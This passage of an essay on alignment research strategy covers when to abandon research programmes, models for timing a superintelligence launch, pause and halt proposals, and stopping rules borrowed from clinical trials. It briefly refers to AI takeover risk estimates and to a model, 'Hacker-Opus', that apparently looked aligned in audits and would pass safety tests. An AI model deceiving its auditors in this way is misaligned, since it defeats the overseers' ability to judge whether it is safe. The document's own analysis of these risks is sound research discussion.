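| Someone else | Good | $8.4 million |
| Someone else | Bad | $9.4 million |

Students gave the most money to a division when they had picked it themselves and it had then done badly. Students who had inherited the decision gave a failing division $3.6 million less. A failing division might need extra money to recover, but that can't explain the gap because it applied equally to both groups. Students who made the choice may have had more faith in their division from the beginning, but that can't explain much of the gap, because when results were good, choosing made a difference of only $0.8 million.

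In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer randomly assigned 60 people buying season tickets to a university theatre to pay the full price of $15 or a discounted price of $13 or $8. Once someone has bought a ticket, its price is a sunk cost. They can't get the money back, so the price should not affect whether they go. Over the first half of the season, people who had paid full price went to 4.1 plays on average, while both discount groups averaged 3.3. In the second half, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

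The same paper describes a case very like the nuclear bomber. Arkes and Blumer asked 48 people to imagine that their company had spent 90% of the budget for a plane that radar couldn't detect when a competitor began selling a better one. Forty-one said they would spend the remaining 10%. Of 60 people asked about spending the same amount with nothing already spent, only ten said they would.

Later work suggests that the effect is real but often small. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Klein and colleagues asked more than 6,000 people in 36 groups to imagine having a ticket to a football game on a freezing day. They were somewhat more willing to go if they had paid for the ticket than if it had been free. But when Ashraf, Berry and Shapiro (2010) sold water disinfectant to about 1,000 households in Zambia at randomly varied prices, they found no sign that paying more made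 people more likely to use it. Staw's well-known result is also less secure, because Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993) ran several similar experiments and found little evidence of escalation.

Taking past spending into account can also be rational. In *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (2010), the economists McAfee, Mialon and Mialon point out that past investment often carries information. If a project needs an unknown but limited amount of work, someone who has already done a lot of it may be close to finishing. This is true in the log-uniform model of difficulty but not in the Pareto model. McAfee and colleagues add that people who readily abandon projects get a reputation for it, which makes others reluctant to work with them. The philosopher Robert Nozick noted that sunk costs can also help with self-control. Someone who knows they will hate to waste a ticket can buy it now to make sure they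 go later.

Alignment researchers have such reasons to continue too. A team that has spent five years on a method has skills and data that make the sixth year more productive, and young researchers are unlikely to join a field whose funders leave after every bad result. Unlike "we have put too much into this to stop", these reasons are about the future, so someone with no stake in the original decision can check them. Staw's experiment and ARIA's experience both suggest that the person who started a programme should not be the only one to judge it.

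### Whether a rule can identify a failing programme

Even an unbiased judge would need to know what to look for. In 1970, the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed that scientists judge a whole research programme, meaning a series of theories that share a few central assumptions. When a prediction fails, researchers usually keep those assumptions and change something else. Lakatos called a programme progressive if the changes lead to new predictions and some of these come true, and degenerating if the changes only explain away failures.

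Astronomy has examples of keeping a theory both successfully and unsuccessfully. In the 19th century, Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and in 1846 they found Neptune close to where they had calculated it would be. Mercury's orbit didn't match the theory either, so they proposed another planet, Vulcan. Nobody ever found it, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity. Both proposals tried to save Newton's theory by adding a planet, and only later observations showed which one was right.

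Lakatos accepted that a degenerating programme could recover. In 1815 the chemist William Prout suggested that the atomic weights of all elements were whole multiples of hydrogen's. Careful measurements contradicted this for about a century, most obviously for chlorine, with a weight of about 35.5. Then scientists discovered that chlorine is a mixture of atoms with weights close to 35 and 37, and Prout turned out to be roughly right.

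Paul Feyerabend, a friend of Lakatos, replied that this concession made the standard useless. If a programme may always recover, researchers can't use the standard to decide when to leave unless it includes a time limit, and any limit would be arbitrary. He asked, "If you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" Anyone with a 50-year limit would have given up on Prout's programme.

Lakatos answered that a scientist may rationally stay with a degenerating programme but must not deny its poor record. He added that journals should reject its papers and foundations should refuse to fund it. Feyerabend objected that this let institutions impose the rule for stopping that Lakatos had not given, because a scientist without money or publications has in practice been told to stop. That is a fair description of what happened to Rosenblatt. But somebody has to divide a limited budget, and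 a foundation that refuses to judge programmes will still choose between them, but for worse reasons.

In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), Larry Laudan separated the decision to accept a theory from the decision to pursue it, which Lakatos and Feyerabend had tended to treat as one. Accepting a theory means treating it as true, or at least relying on it, while pursuing it means spending time developing it. Laudan thought scientists should accept the approach that has solved the most important problems but may pursue the one that is currently solving them fastest. Suppose an old approach has solved 100 problems and adds two a year, while a new one has solved ten and adds eight a year. An engineer building a bridge should use the old approach, but a student choosing a thesis topic could sensibly work on the new one.

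Laudan's test fits alignment better than Lakatos's, because alignment researchers mainly want to solve problems, not predict new facts. A serious weakness is that researchers usually solve the easiest problems first, so a fast rate of solving them may show only that a field has not reached the hard part. By this test, reducing measurable faults such as sycophancy would look far more worth pursuing than learning to check a system more capable than its overseers. The test also can't be applied to a new approach, which has no rate to measure.

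### Paying for ideas that are probably wrong

Philosophers have since tried to define more exactly what makes an idea worth pursuing. In *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons* (2022), Will Fleisher argues that there are good reasons to work on an idea besides evidence that it is true. For example, it may be easy to test, or likely to teach people something even if it fails. Šešelja and Weber (2012) apply a similar distinction to continental drift, which Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 and most geologists rejected until the 1960s. They argue that geologists had reasons not to accept the theory, which lacked a convincing mechanism, but were wrong to treat it as unworthy of further work.

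Philip Kitcher argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that a group can also have reason to divide its work between approaches when every member thinks the same one is best. Suppose ten teams can choose between approach A, which has a 40% chance of success, and approach B, which has a 20% chance. Five teams are enough to give either approach its full chance, and the two chances are independent. If every team chooses A, the overall chance of success is 40%. If five teams work on each, it is 52%, so half the teams should work on B even though all ten expect it to fail.

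This argument applies to alignment only if B could succeed even when the other approach fails. If both depend on the same doubtful assumption, splitting the teams between them helps much less. A funder who wants to protect against mistakes should therefore look for approaches that would fail for different reasons, and be more reluctant to close the last team working on one of them than one of five teams. On this reasoning, now that DeepMind and Anthropic have both turned away from trying to fully explain how models work, it is more valuable for someone else to continue that work.

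Separating pursuit from acceptance also allows a funder to stop without claiming to have refuted anything. ALPAC tried to do this when it recommended less money for practical translation and more for linguistics, but its readers took the recommendation as a verdict on machine translation itself. DeepMind's interpretability team was clearer when it set sparse autoencoders aside, because it said what might lead it to resume that work. A later researcher can disagree with that decision without first having to dispel a belief that the method has been proved worthless.

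Feyerabend's question of why not wait a little longer also has a better answer in alignment than in most of science, because an alignment method has a deadline. The discovery that rescued Prout's idea came a century later, and the idea was no worse for the delay. But a funder who expects superintelligence in about ten years can stop paying for an alignment method that needs thirty, even if they still think it would work.

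## How long it is worth delaying AI for more alignment research

Governments and companies can partly choose the deadline for alignment research. If they delayed superintelligence by 20 years, a method that needs 30 years might become worth funding. But during the delay, people would remain exposed to the dangers an aligned superintelligence could have removed, such as pandemics, nuclear war and perhaps old age. Waiting is worthwhile only while another year of research removes more risk than another year of exposure to these dangers adds.

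### A rule for when to stop waiting

Let *m*, the background hazard, be the yearly chance of a disaster that superintelligence would have prevented. Let *P* be the chance that launching superintelligence causes a catastrophe, and suppose research lowers *P* at a relative rate *s*. If *s* is 5% a year, a 40% risk falls to about 38% after one year. For simplicity, assume that the launch happens all at once and that a successful launch ends the background hazard for good.

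The chance that a launch after *t* years turns out well is the chance of getting that far, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds:

e^(−*mt*) × (1 − *P*)

Waiting a little longer costs *m*(1 − *P*) per year, because a disaster in the meantime rules out a launch that would have succeeded with probability 1 − *P*. It gains *sP* per year, the amount by which research lowers the risk. The two are equal when

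*P* = *m*/(*s* + *m*)

Above this level of risk, people should wait, and below it they should launch. If the risk starts at *P*₀, reaching this level takes ln(*P*₀/*P*)/*s* years. Here are three cases that all start from a risk of 50%:

| Background hazard per year | Safety progress per year | Risk at the best launch date | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 5% | 3.8% | 51 years |
| 0.2% | 50% | 0.4% | 10 years |
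| 2.5% | 5% | 33% | 8 years |

The 0.2% is an invented figure for the yearly chance that something other than AI destroys humanity, and it adds up to about 18% over a century. The 2.5% represents ordinary mortality. Someone with a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year can expect to live another 40 years. The first and third rows have the same alignment problem and the same researchers, but the third counts individual deaths as well as extinction. That difference alone cuts the wait from 51 years to eight and raises the acceptable risk from about one in 26 to one in three.

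In a 2021 model, Binder weighed the accumulating risk of waiting against the one-off risk of launching and reached the same condition, as Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

The rule also shows why countries might disagree about when to launch even if they agreed about the technology, since a government that feels threatened is more likely to launch early. Suppose that *s* is 10%. With a background hazard of 0.1% a year, humanity as a whole should wait until the risk from launching falls to 1%. A government that saw a 1% yearly chance of being destroyed in a war would want to launch once it fell to 9%. If research cut the risk from 12% to 6%, that government would launch while everyone else would be better off waiting, much like a company that tolerates more risk than society should.

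### Bostrom's case for a short delay

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), takes what he calls a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. He thinks that, on this view, launching superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease than like Russian roulette.

Bostrom's simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that an aligned superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at about 0.07%, the rate for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. Average remaining life would be about 1,400 years. If *P* is the risk of catastrophe, launching now adds to life expectancy as long as (1 − *P*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which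 is true for any *P* below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Few people would accept a 97% chance of death for a small chance of living to 1,400, and Bostrom does not propose it. If research is making AI safer, people can do better by waiting a while. The table gives the best delay from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for a starting risk of 50%, with and without a 3% yearly discount on the value of future years of life.

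| Risk removed each year | No discounting | 3% discounting | 3% discounting, and life after AGI twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Never launch | Launch now |
| 0.1% | Launch now | 142 years | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | 29 years | Launch now |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years |

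*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* finds that, without discounting, the best delay is longest when alignment research progresses at a moderate rate. Fast research soon makes AI safe enough to launch, and very slow research isn't worth waiting for, because people would die of other causes before the risk had fallen much. This result is uncomfortable for alignment researchers, because a lack of progress would be a reason to launch sooner.

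The middle column shows that the result is fragile. At a 3% discount rate, 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 years today, and the 40 years that people already expect are worth about 18. Launching now then makes sense only if the risk is below 44%. At a 50% risk, people would do better to keep the life they already expect, so the best choice is to wait a very long time if progress is slow and never to launch if there is none. If life after AGI would be twice as good, the result holds again. So the effect of slow progress depends on how much people would value centuries of extra life, which is much harder to find out than their views on AI. When research removes at least 10% of the risk each year, the discount rate and the quality of life after AGI matter far less.

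People might also value their first 40 extra years more than their last 40. When Bostrom allows for this, the delays become somewhat longer. If the risk started at 50% and fell by 10% a year, people would wait 8.4 years and launch with a 21% chance that everyone dies. If it started at 80% and fell by only 1% a year, they would wait almost 32 years and launch with a 58% chance that everyone dies.

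Bostrom's model probably overstates the harm of short delays, because it uses a constant 2.5% annual chance of death. He puts deaths at about 170,000 a day, which is roughly 0.76% of the world's population a year. This average is low because most people are fairly young. In the last of the three cases above, a hazard of 0.76% would lengthen the wait from eight years to about 27. The right wait for people alive today is somewhere between the two, since their death rate will rise as they age.

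The economist Charles Jones reached a similarly mixed result in 2024 with a different model, in which society chooses how many years to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom, the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra wealth loses its value to people who are already rich. If AI also lengthens lives, people should accept a much greater total risk. Longer life is also the main reason for accepting high risks in Bostrom's model, so anyone who doubts that superintelligence would cure ageing has little reason to accept such risks on the basis of either model.

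### Pausing late

In Bostrom's more realistic version, safety research speeds up once AGI exists, because researchers can then test the actual system and use it to help them. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and research removes 5% of the risk each year until then. Once AGI arrives, research removes risk at 70% a year for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years after that and 2% from then on. If the risk today is 50%, the best pause after AGI arrives lasts 1.3 years, ending when the rapid progress does. If the risk today is 20%, the best pause is about nine months, and if it is 95%, five years.

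In the same scenario, people who could also choose when AGI arrived would want it immediately, followed by the same 1.3-year pause. Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It depends on the burst of safety research, whose size he assumed, and on developers being able to stop at AGI. Stopping may be hard if AGI can quickly improve itself and several companies reach it within months of each other.

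Bostrom also models safety tests, which replace a fixed launch date with a policy of launching early if tests go well and waiting longer if they don't. In the same scenario, when people start out with no idea how dangerous the system is, tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lower the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. These gains assume that passing the tests is evidence of safety. A system like Hacker-Opus, which looked aligned in ordinary audits, would pass and be launched sooner when it should be delayed.

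Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also argues for slowing down late. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models then were too weak to show the faults researchers needed to study. He considers current models an almost endless source of insight into how alignment goes wrong. In terms of the formula, he thinks *s* was tiny in 2023 and is large today.

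If AI developers wait until late to pause, nobody may be ready to do it. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of reinforcement learning from human feedback, thinks that building AI as fast and as easily as possible would carry something like a 50% chance of an AI takeover. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, says that developers should probably slow down now, until there is enough security, governance and risk management to slow down sharply later. The need for this preparation is a good reason to delay early, even if research during the delay achieves little.

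### Future people and an unknown rate of progress

The most serious objection to Bostrom's case for short delays is that it leaves out future generations. If humanity survives, far more people may live in the future than are alive today, and a catastrophe would prevent those lives. Someone who gives them much weight should replace the hazard of individual death in the formula with the hazard of extinction, and would then wait for decades in many cases. Bostrom accepts that this matters but leaves it for later work. He warns that his results don't settle which date would be best overall, and cites his 2003 argument that even very long delays can be justified if they make extinction less likely.

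Existing people would not agree on a date either. Someone who is 85 or seriously ill gains little from a safer launch in 20 years, while a healthy child can wait. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would bring the best date forward, because poor, sick and old people have less to lose and less time left. But many of them have grandchildren, and many people with decades to live have ageing parents, so it is hard to say how much people's own life expectancy determines which date they would want.

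The other large unknown is *s*. The log-uniform example from earlier gives some idea of its range. When effort grew by 25% a year, the chance that alignment was still unsolved fell to 77% after ten years, a decline of about 2.6% a year. When effort doubled every year, the chance fell to 30%, a decline of about 12% a year. Suppose these rates continue, a launch without a solution carries a 50% risk, and a solution removes that risk.

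| Whose deaths count | Wait if *s* is 2.6% | Wait if *s* is 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Individual deaths (*m* = 2.5%) | Under 1 year | 9 years |
| Only extinction (*m* = 0.2%) | 75 years | 28 years |

Better news about alignment research, such as an encouraging paper on automating it, would therefore lead someone concerned with people alive today to favour a longer delay, and someone concerned with humanity's survival to favour a shorter one. The delays they prefer could then become more similar.

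Most public disagreement about delay is also partly about *s*. Amodei believes that even an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project disagrees. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he writes that making the risk very small would take many years, even with AI accelerating the research.

Amodei's optimism about research doesn't by itself support a short delay. Suppose two years of work would cut a 50% risk by two-thirds, to about 17%, which is an *s* of 55%. If progress continued at that rate, each further year would still remove so much risk that, under the formula, it would be worth waiting more than four years for the sake of people alive today, and about nine to protect humanity from extinction. Stopping after two years makes sense if progress is about to slow sharply, as in Bostrom's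 scenario, or if waiting is much more dangerous than either hazard implies, which in this example would take an *m* of about 11% a year.

Competition could make *m* that high. If a careful developer waits, a careless one may launch first, and the careful developer should include this risk in *m* along with wars and pandemics. Amodei gives this kind of reason when he says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But an international agreement would reduce this risk, while it would not prevent deaths from old age. Someone who uses competition to argue for a short delay therefore has a strong reason to support such an agreement, which could make a longer delay worthwhile.

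### The case for a long halt

Some people want governments to stop the development of superintelligence. In November 2025 researchers at MIRI, which had by then largely turned from alignment research to policy, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of AI training runs, tracks AI chips and bans research that leads towards superintelligence. People could keep using existing AI. The halt would last until development could continue without the risk of extinction. The researchers acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

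A month earlier, the Future of Life Institute had published its much shorter *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would stay in place until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably.

Supporters of a halt believe that nobody is close to knowing how to align a superintelligence. One reader who discussed the AI Futures Project's plans online gave a 98% chance that the leading companies' current course ends in extinction or the loss of any real human control. Another thought that people today might be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon. An error in alignment would be irreversible, whereas a halt that lasted too long could still be lifted.

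Given those beliefs, the formula supports them. If the risk is 99%, research removes 2% of it a year and the background hazard is 0.2%, the best wait is about 120 years. Even on Bostrom's person-affecting view, with no discounting, the best wait is 58 years if the risk starts at 99% and falls by 0.1% a year. If the risk doesn't fall, it is best never to launch. People who reject a halt should therefore dispute the size of the risk, the speed of research or whether a halt would work. “AI has great benefits” isn't a sufficient argument, because a halt's supporters mostly agree. Bostrom notes, for example, that Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty of unlimited duration but seem to favor building superintelligence eventually.

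Both proposals have an end condition, but neither describes evidence that would meet it. "Broad scientific consensus" could mean 60% of alignment researchers or 95% of all computer scientists, and safety could mean a risk of 1% or one in a billion. The available tests would not show that a superintelligence is safe, since audits of weaker models reveal little about it and no general method can certify it. A theory of how AI systems acquire goals might provide enough evidence if it correctly predicted the behaviour of many new models before anyone trained them. A long record of experiments in which AI systems tried to deceive their overseers and failed every time might also be enough. A halt makes such evidence harder to collect because it stops developers from building new, more capable models. Researchers could still learn a great deal from existing models, which companies would no longer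 be replacing every few months.

Yudkowsky and Soares would leave the decision to people with enhanced intelligence. Someone who had worked on the AI Futures Project's plans said in an online discussion of them that substantially raising the whole population's intelligence was almost impossible within 30 years and still very unlikely within 60. Enhancing a small group would be quicker, but some of its members might join the AI race. If a halt could end only after the whole population had been enhanced, it would have to last at least a generation.

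A bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders goes further and would outlaw superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). A later Congress could repeal the law, but solving alignment would not by itself end the ban.

### The case against an indefinite delay

A permanent ban on superintelligence is hard to justify if the yearly risk of other fatal disasters never falls. Even a small constant risk makes disaster certain in the long run, so launching at some point is always better than never launching. The conclusion changes if people can reduce that risk by other means. If launching superintelligence carries a fixed 50% risk, never building it is better as long as humanity has more than an even chance of avoiding every other fatal disaster for good. Better vaccines and fewer nuclear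 weapons might make that possible, but relying on such measures for thousands of years would be risky.

Long delays also harm people who will never benefit from them. At the current rate, about 1.2 billion people would die during a 20-year halt. An aligned superintelligence might have saved many of them, although a launch that went wrong would have killed them all much earlier.

Bostrom's strongest argument against indefinite delay is that a real pause may differ greatly from the one people asked for:

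- If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when it would help.
- A pause with an exemption for national security could move AI into secret military projects.
- If chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, its end could bring a sudden jump in capability.
- A pause that people accept as brief could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

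He lists about ten more, including a recession, cheating that leads to conflict between states, and enforcement so strict that it becomes totalitarian. He gives no probabilities, and critics of a pause can't simply add these dangers together, because some exclude others. For example, a pause that everyone evades is unlikely to involve totalitarian enforcement. But supporters can't assume an ideal pause either, because a badly run one lowers *s* and raises *m* in the formula, and could leave people worse off than no pause.

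Research on learning algorithms makes the sudden jump especially hard to prevent. Inspectors can count data centres, but during a halt that lasts decades, someone might find a way to build superintelligence on ordinary computers. One critic of the AI Futures Project's plan therefore wanted to restrict publication of this research. A co-author of the plan replied that this would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, and another participant pointed out that if both governments knew of a very efficient algorithm, each could use it secretly. MIRI's draft treaty has the same problem, which grows the longer the halt lasts.

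Given such problems, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that they aren't sure the benefits of slowing AI outweigh the downsides, especially if governments regulate badly. They would rather prepare now and act only if automated AI research crosses a threshold of severe risk. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies took a similar position in a July 2026 open letter, which Zvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They asked the US government to help develop the tools for slowing AI down, but did not ask it to use them yet.

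### A decade's delay

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed something between a short pause and a halt. Its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. *AI 2040* describes what the group thinks should happen instead. In this scenario, the United States and China agree to a slowdown that each can verify, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

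Under the plan, companies would spread AI development over about a decade instead of a single year, and would keep working for most of that time, according to Axios' *First look*. They would have to publish nearly everything except the models themselves, so that outsiders could check their safety work. The plan includes a complete pause of only a couple of years, according to Semafor's *View*. Even with this delay, only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports.

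Ten years is close to the best wait in several of the cases above. If the risk starts at 50% and research removes 10% of it a year, Bostrom's best wait ranges from 6.7 to 11.3 years. The plan also lets researchers study steadily more capable models, which a full halt would not. But the plan's date is part of a scenario and doesn't come from a calculation like Bostrom's. One of the plan's authors said a full halt was a serious option that "might even be better".

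The plan's obvious weakness is political. Semafor compares it to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly put aside self-interest. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, told Axios that it is still good to recommend the right policy to an audience that probably won't listen. That is reasonable for a plan, but researchers shouldn't count on having those ten years when they choose what to work on.

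AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, considers what the United States could do alone. It proposes a temporary pause until the government has rules under which training can resume. Under the rules the group thinks best, independent assessors would estimate each company's risk, which would be capped at perhaps 1% a month. In the group's illustration, developing AI at full speed carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and the rules lower this to about 40% while keeping the country ahead of China. If three companies each run a 1% risk every month, the total reaches 40% in about 17 months. The group calls such a limit enormously high, and it is far higher than aviation would accept. Its advantage over a pause "until it is safe" is that an assessor can tell whether a company has exceeded it.

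### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that training would begin in January instead of November, or later if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety. Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

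The delay has a date and a condition, although Anthropic itself judges whether it has met the condition. For the longer term, Amodei favors checkpoints at which a model that reached a certain capability level could advance only with evidence of specific safety properties, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. He opposes a general halt as infeasible and undesirable. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that if Anthropic ever came to believe that building AI safely was impossible, "we would stop". This commitment is as vague about what evidence would make Anthropic stop as the end condition of a halt is about what evidence would let work resume.

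Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, an estimate he thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because the company's other research continues. Waiting before using each new model for AI research would have a larger effect. If Anthropic kept up its experimental 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei suggests for legislation, would postpone it by about two months.

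Even if research cut risk by 50% a year, three more days of research would lower a 50% risk by only about 0.2 percentage points. The six weeks are more useful for fixing problems in Anthropic's own next model than for giving everyone else more time.

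## How to write a stopping rule in advance

A stopping rule is a condition, set in advance, for ending or cutting back a line of work. None of the organisations that stopped alignment programmes seems to have written one down. Medical statisticians, research funders and a former professional poker player have developed methods for writing such rules. Alignment researchers could adapt these methods, though some of the assumptions behind them don't hold for alignment.

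### Futility stopping in clinical trials

Medicine has the most exact stopping rules. A large drug trial can take years, and the results halfway through may already make success unlikely. Ending the trial at that point is called futility stopping, and it saves money and spares patients a treatment that probably doesn't help. According to *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, a good rule will probably stop a trial if the treatment has no effect and probably won't if it has one.

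The usual method is to schedule one or more interim looks at the data. At each look, a statistician calculates the trial's conditional power, which is the chance that it will end with a statistically significant benefit, given the results so far and an assumption about the results still to come. The protocol usually recommends stopping if this chance falls below 20% or some lower figure. Ortega‐Villa, Grieco and colleagues (2025), in *Futility Monitoring in Clinical Trials*, give the formula:

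Φ((*b* + θ(1 − *t*) − 1.96) / √(1 − *t*))

*t* is the share of the data already collected, *b* is the drug's score so far, and 1.96 is the score it needs by the end. θ is the score the statistician would expect from a whole trial, so *b* + θ(1 − *t*) is the expected final score. Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution.

Whether to stop can depend on the value assumed for θ. In one example, a trial is halfway through and has a score of 0.21. If the drug works as well as the trial's designers hoped, θ is 3, the expected final score is 1.71, and the chance of reaching 1.96 is 36%. If the second half goes like the first, the expected final score is 0.42 and the chance is about 1%. Under a rule that stops the trial when this chance is below 20%, the trial would continue under the first assumption and stop under the second.

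This choice mattered in LUME-Lung 2, a trial of the drug nintedanib for lung cancer. In March 2011, with about half the data in, conditional power was 10% on the current trend and 62% on the designers' original assumption. The monitoring board used the current trend, and because 10% was below the 20% threshold, it recommended that the trial stop enrolling patients. But when researchers analysed the data in 2012, patients on nintedanib had done better, by a margin that was just statistically significant. The interim analysis had relied on the investigators to judge whether each patient's cancer had grown, whereas the final analysis used independent reviewers.

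Ortega-Villa and colleagues recommend using the original assumption, because early trends are erratic and every extra check gives a good drug another chance to fail through bad luck. If a trial would normally have a 10% chance of missing a real benefit, checking it six times and stopping whenever conditional power on the current trend is below 20% raises that chance to 31%. Under the original assumption, the chance stays at or below 12.5%, however often statisticians check.

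An alignment team could ask whether an approach could still deliver in time if it were as good as they first hoped. If the answer is no, they should stop. A yes is a weaker reason to continue than a no is to stop, because most teams start out too hopeful.

Trials also separate the people who run the work from the people who judge it. Many have an independent monitoring board, and in some trials only the board and a statistician see the interim results. A trial of antibiotics for urinary infections, *Pivmecillinam with Amoxicillin/Clavulanic acid as step down oral therapy*, has one interim analysis after half of its patients have joined. Its board will call the trial futile if the chance of success is below 5%. The investigators make the final decision, but if they reject the board's advice, they must explain why in writing.

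In practice, many medical trials stop without criteria written in advance. *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early* (Walter, Han and colleagues, 2020) examined 52 trials that ended for futility and found that 58% had no such criteria. Almost a third didn't report who made the decision. Stopping was probably reasonable in most cases, but readers often couldn't tell what the decision was based on. Alignment organisations are therefore not unusually careless, since medicine has far better measurements and also finds it hard to commit to stopping rules in advance.

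Ortega‐Villa and colleagues also distinguish a treatment that doesn't work from a trial that can't show whether it does. One trial of blood thinners for COVID-19 patients stopped because only five of its first 558 patients had any of the serious outcomes the drugs were meant to prevent, too few to compare the treatments. OpenAI's Superalignment team was reportedly short of computing power, so its closure also doesn't show whether its approach would have worked.

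### Staged funding and kill criteria

A funder can pay in stages even without anything like a trial. In 1981 the economists Kevin Roberts and Martin Weitzman analysed projects that cost money at every stage, pay off only at the end, and teach the funder something along the way. Such a project can be worth starting even if committing to finish it would lose money.

Suppose a project has a 30% chance of working and would then be worth $30 million. The first stage costs $1 million and the second $9 million. A funder who commits to both can expect to lose $1 million, because 30% of $30 million is $9 million and the total cost is $10 million. But if the first stage reveals whether the project will work, the funder can stop if it won't, which turns the expected loss into an expected gain of $5.3 million. A funder who always pays for the second stage gets none of this improvement.

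DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, asks for something similar in plain language. George Heilmeier, who ran it in the mid-1970s, wrote a list of questions for anyone proposing a project. They include what the project is trying to do, how people do it today, what is new about the approach, and what it will cost. The last is what midterm and final "exams" will check for success. The midterm is the most useful part for deciding when to stop, because the proposer must describe a failing result before receiving any money.

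The former poker player Annie Duke wrote *Quit* (2022), a book about walking away, according to Wharton Executive Education's *Annie Duke*. She advises people to set "kill criteria" before they start, while they are calm, and to include both a state and a date. Quotewise gives her formula as "If by (date), I have/haven't (reached a particular state), I'll quit." The date keeps people from saying for years that they are nearly there, and the state tells them what to decide when the date arrives. According to the podcast Coaching for Leaders, Duke also recommends asking for help judging from someone who cares about you but not about your feelings.

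Her advice comes largely from poker, where players learn quickly whether they should have folded, but researchers may never learn whether they should have stopped. Still, experiments on escalation of commitment support deciding early when to stop, since people give more money to a failing project if they chose it themselves.

### Testing the doubtful step first

A stopping rule works better if researchers arrange the work so that serious problems show up early. The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt used to start projects with the easy parts, then reach the hard part and find an obstacle that made the rest useless. In *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, he recommends starting with whichever step gives the most information per unit of time. That is often the step most likely to fail, but a quick step can be worth doing first even if it will probably succeed.

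In his example, a project succeeds only if two tasks both succeed. The easy task takes 30 minutes and has a 90% chance of success, and the hard one takes four hours and has a 40% chance. Starting with the easy task gives a 10% chance of saving four hours, or 24 minutes on average. Starting with the hard task gives a 60% chance of saving 30 minutes, or 18 minutes on average, so the easy task should come first. If the hard task took only two hours, it should come first. It should also come first, by a small margin, if it takes four hours but failures can show up partway through a task instead of at the end.

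In alignment, the order of the steps often makes a much larger difference. Suppose a programme must find a way to detect hidden aims, which takes six months and has a 35% chance of success, and make that method efficient enough for the largest models, which takes two years and has an 80% chance. Starting with detection saves an average of almost 16 months of wasted work, while starting with efficiency saves about one. A team could easily start with efficiency anyway, because steady engineering progress is easier to show a funder.

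Steinhardt also warns against reading too much into one failure. Someone whose idea fails may have tested only a tiny fraction of the ways to carry it out. He therefore looks for the reason it failed, which may rule out a whole family of methods or be easy to avoid. He reports that after he adopted this approach, his output rose from almost nothing in a year to a project every four months, though he made other changes at the same time.

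### Which assumptions break for alignment

Clinical trial designers agree on what counts as success before the first patient joins, but alignment researchers have no agreed outcome measure, and their audits can miss serious misalignment. Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that conceptual research on alignment is much harder to evaluate than experimental work. Measures that are easy to use may therefore favour experimental programmes over conceptual ones, regardless of which is more valuable.

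A panel of judges can partly make up for a missing measure. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned, proposes a "resolution council" whose members would use their own judgement to settle questions that no clear source can answer. Such a panel could decide in 2029 whether a theory had become useful. Its members might disagree or share the team's mistakes, but a funder could at least choose them before anyone knew the result.

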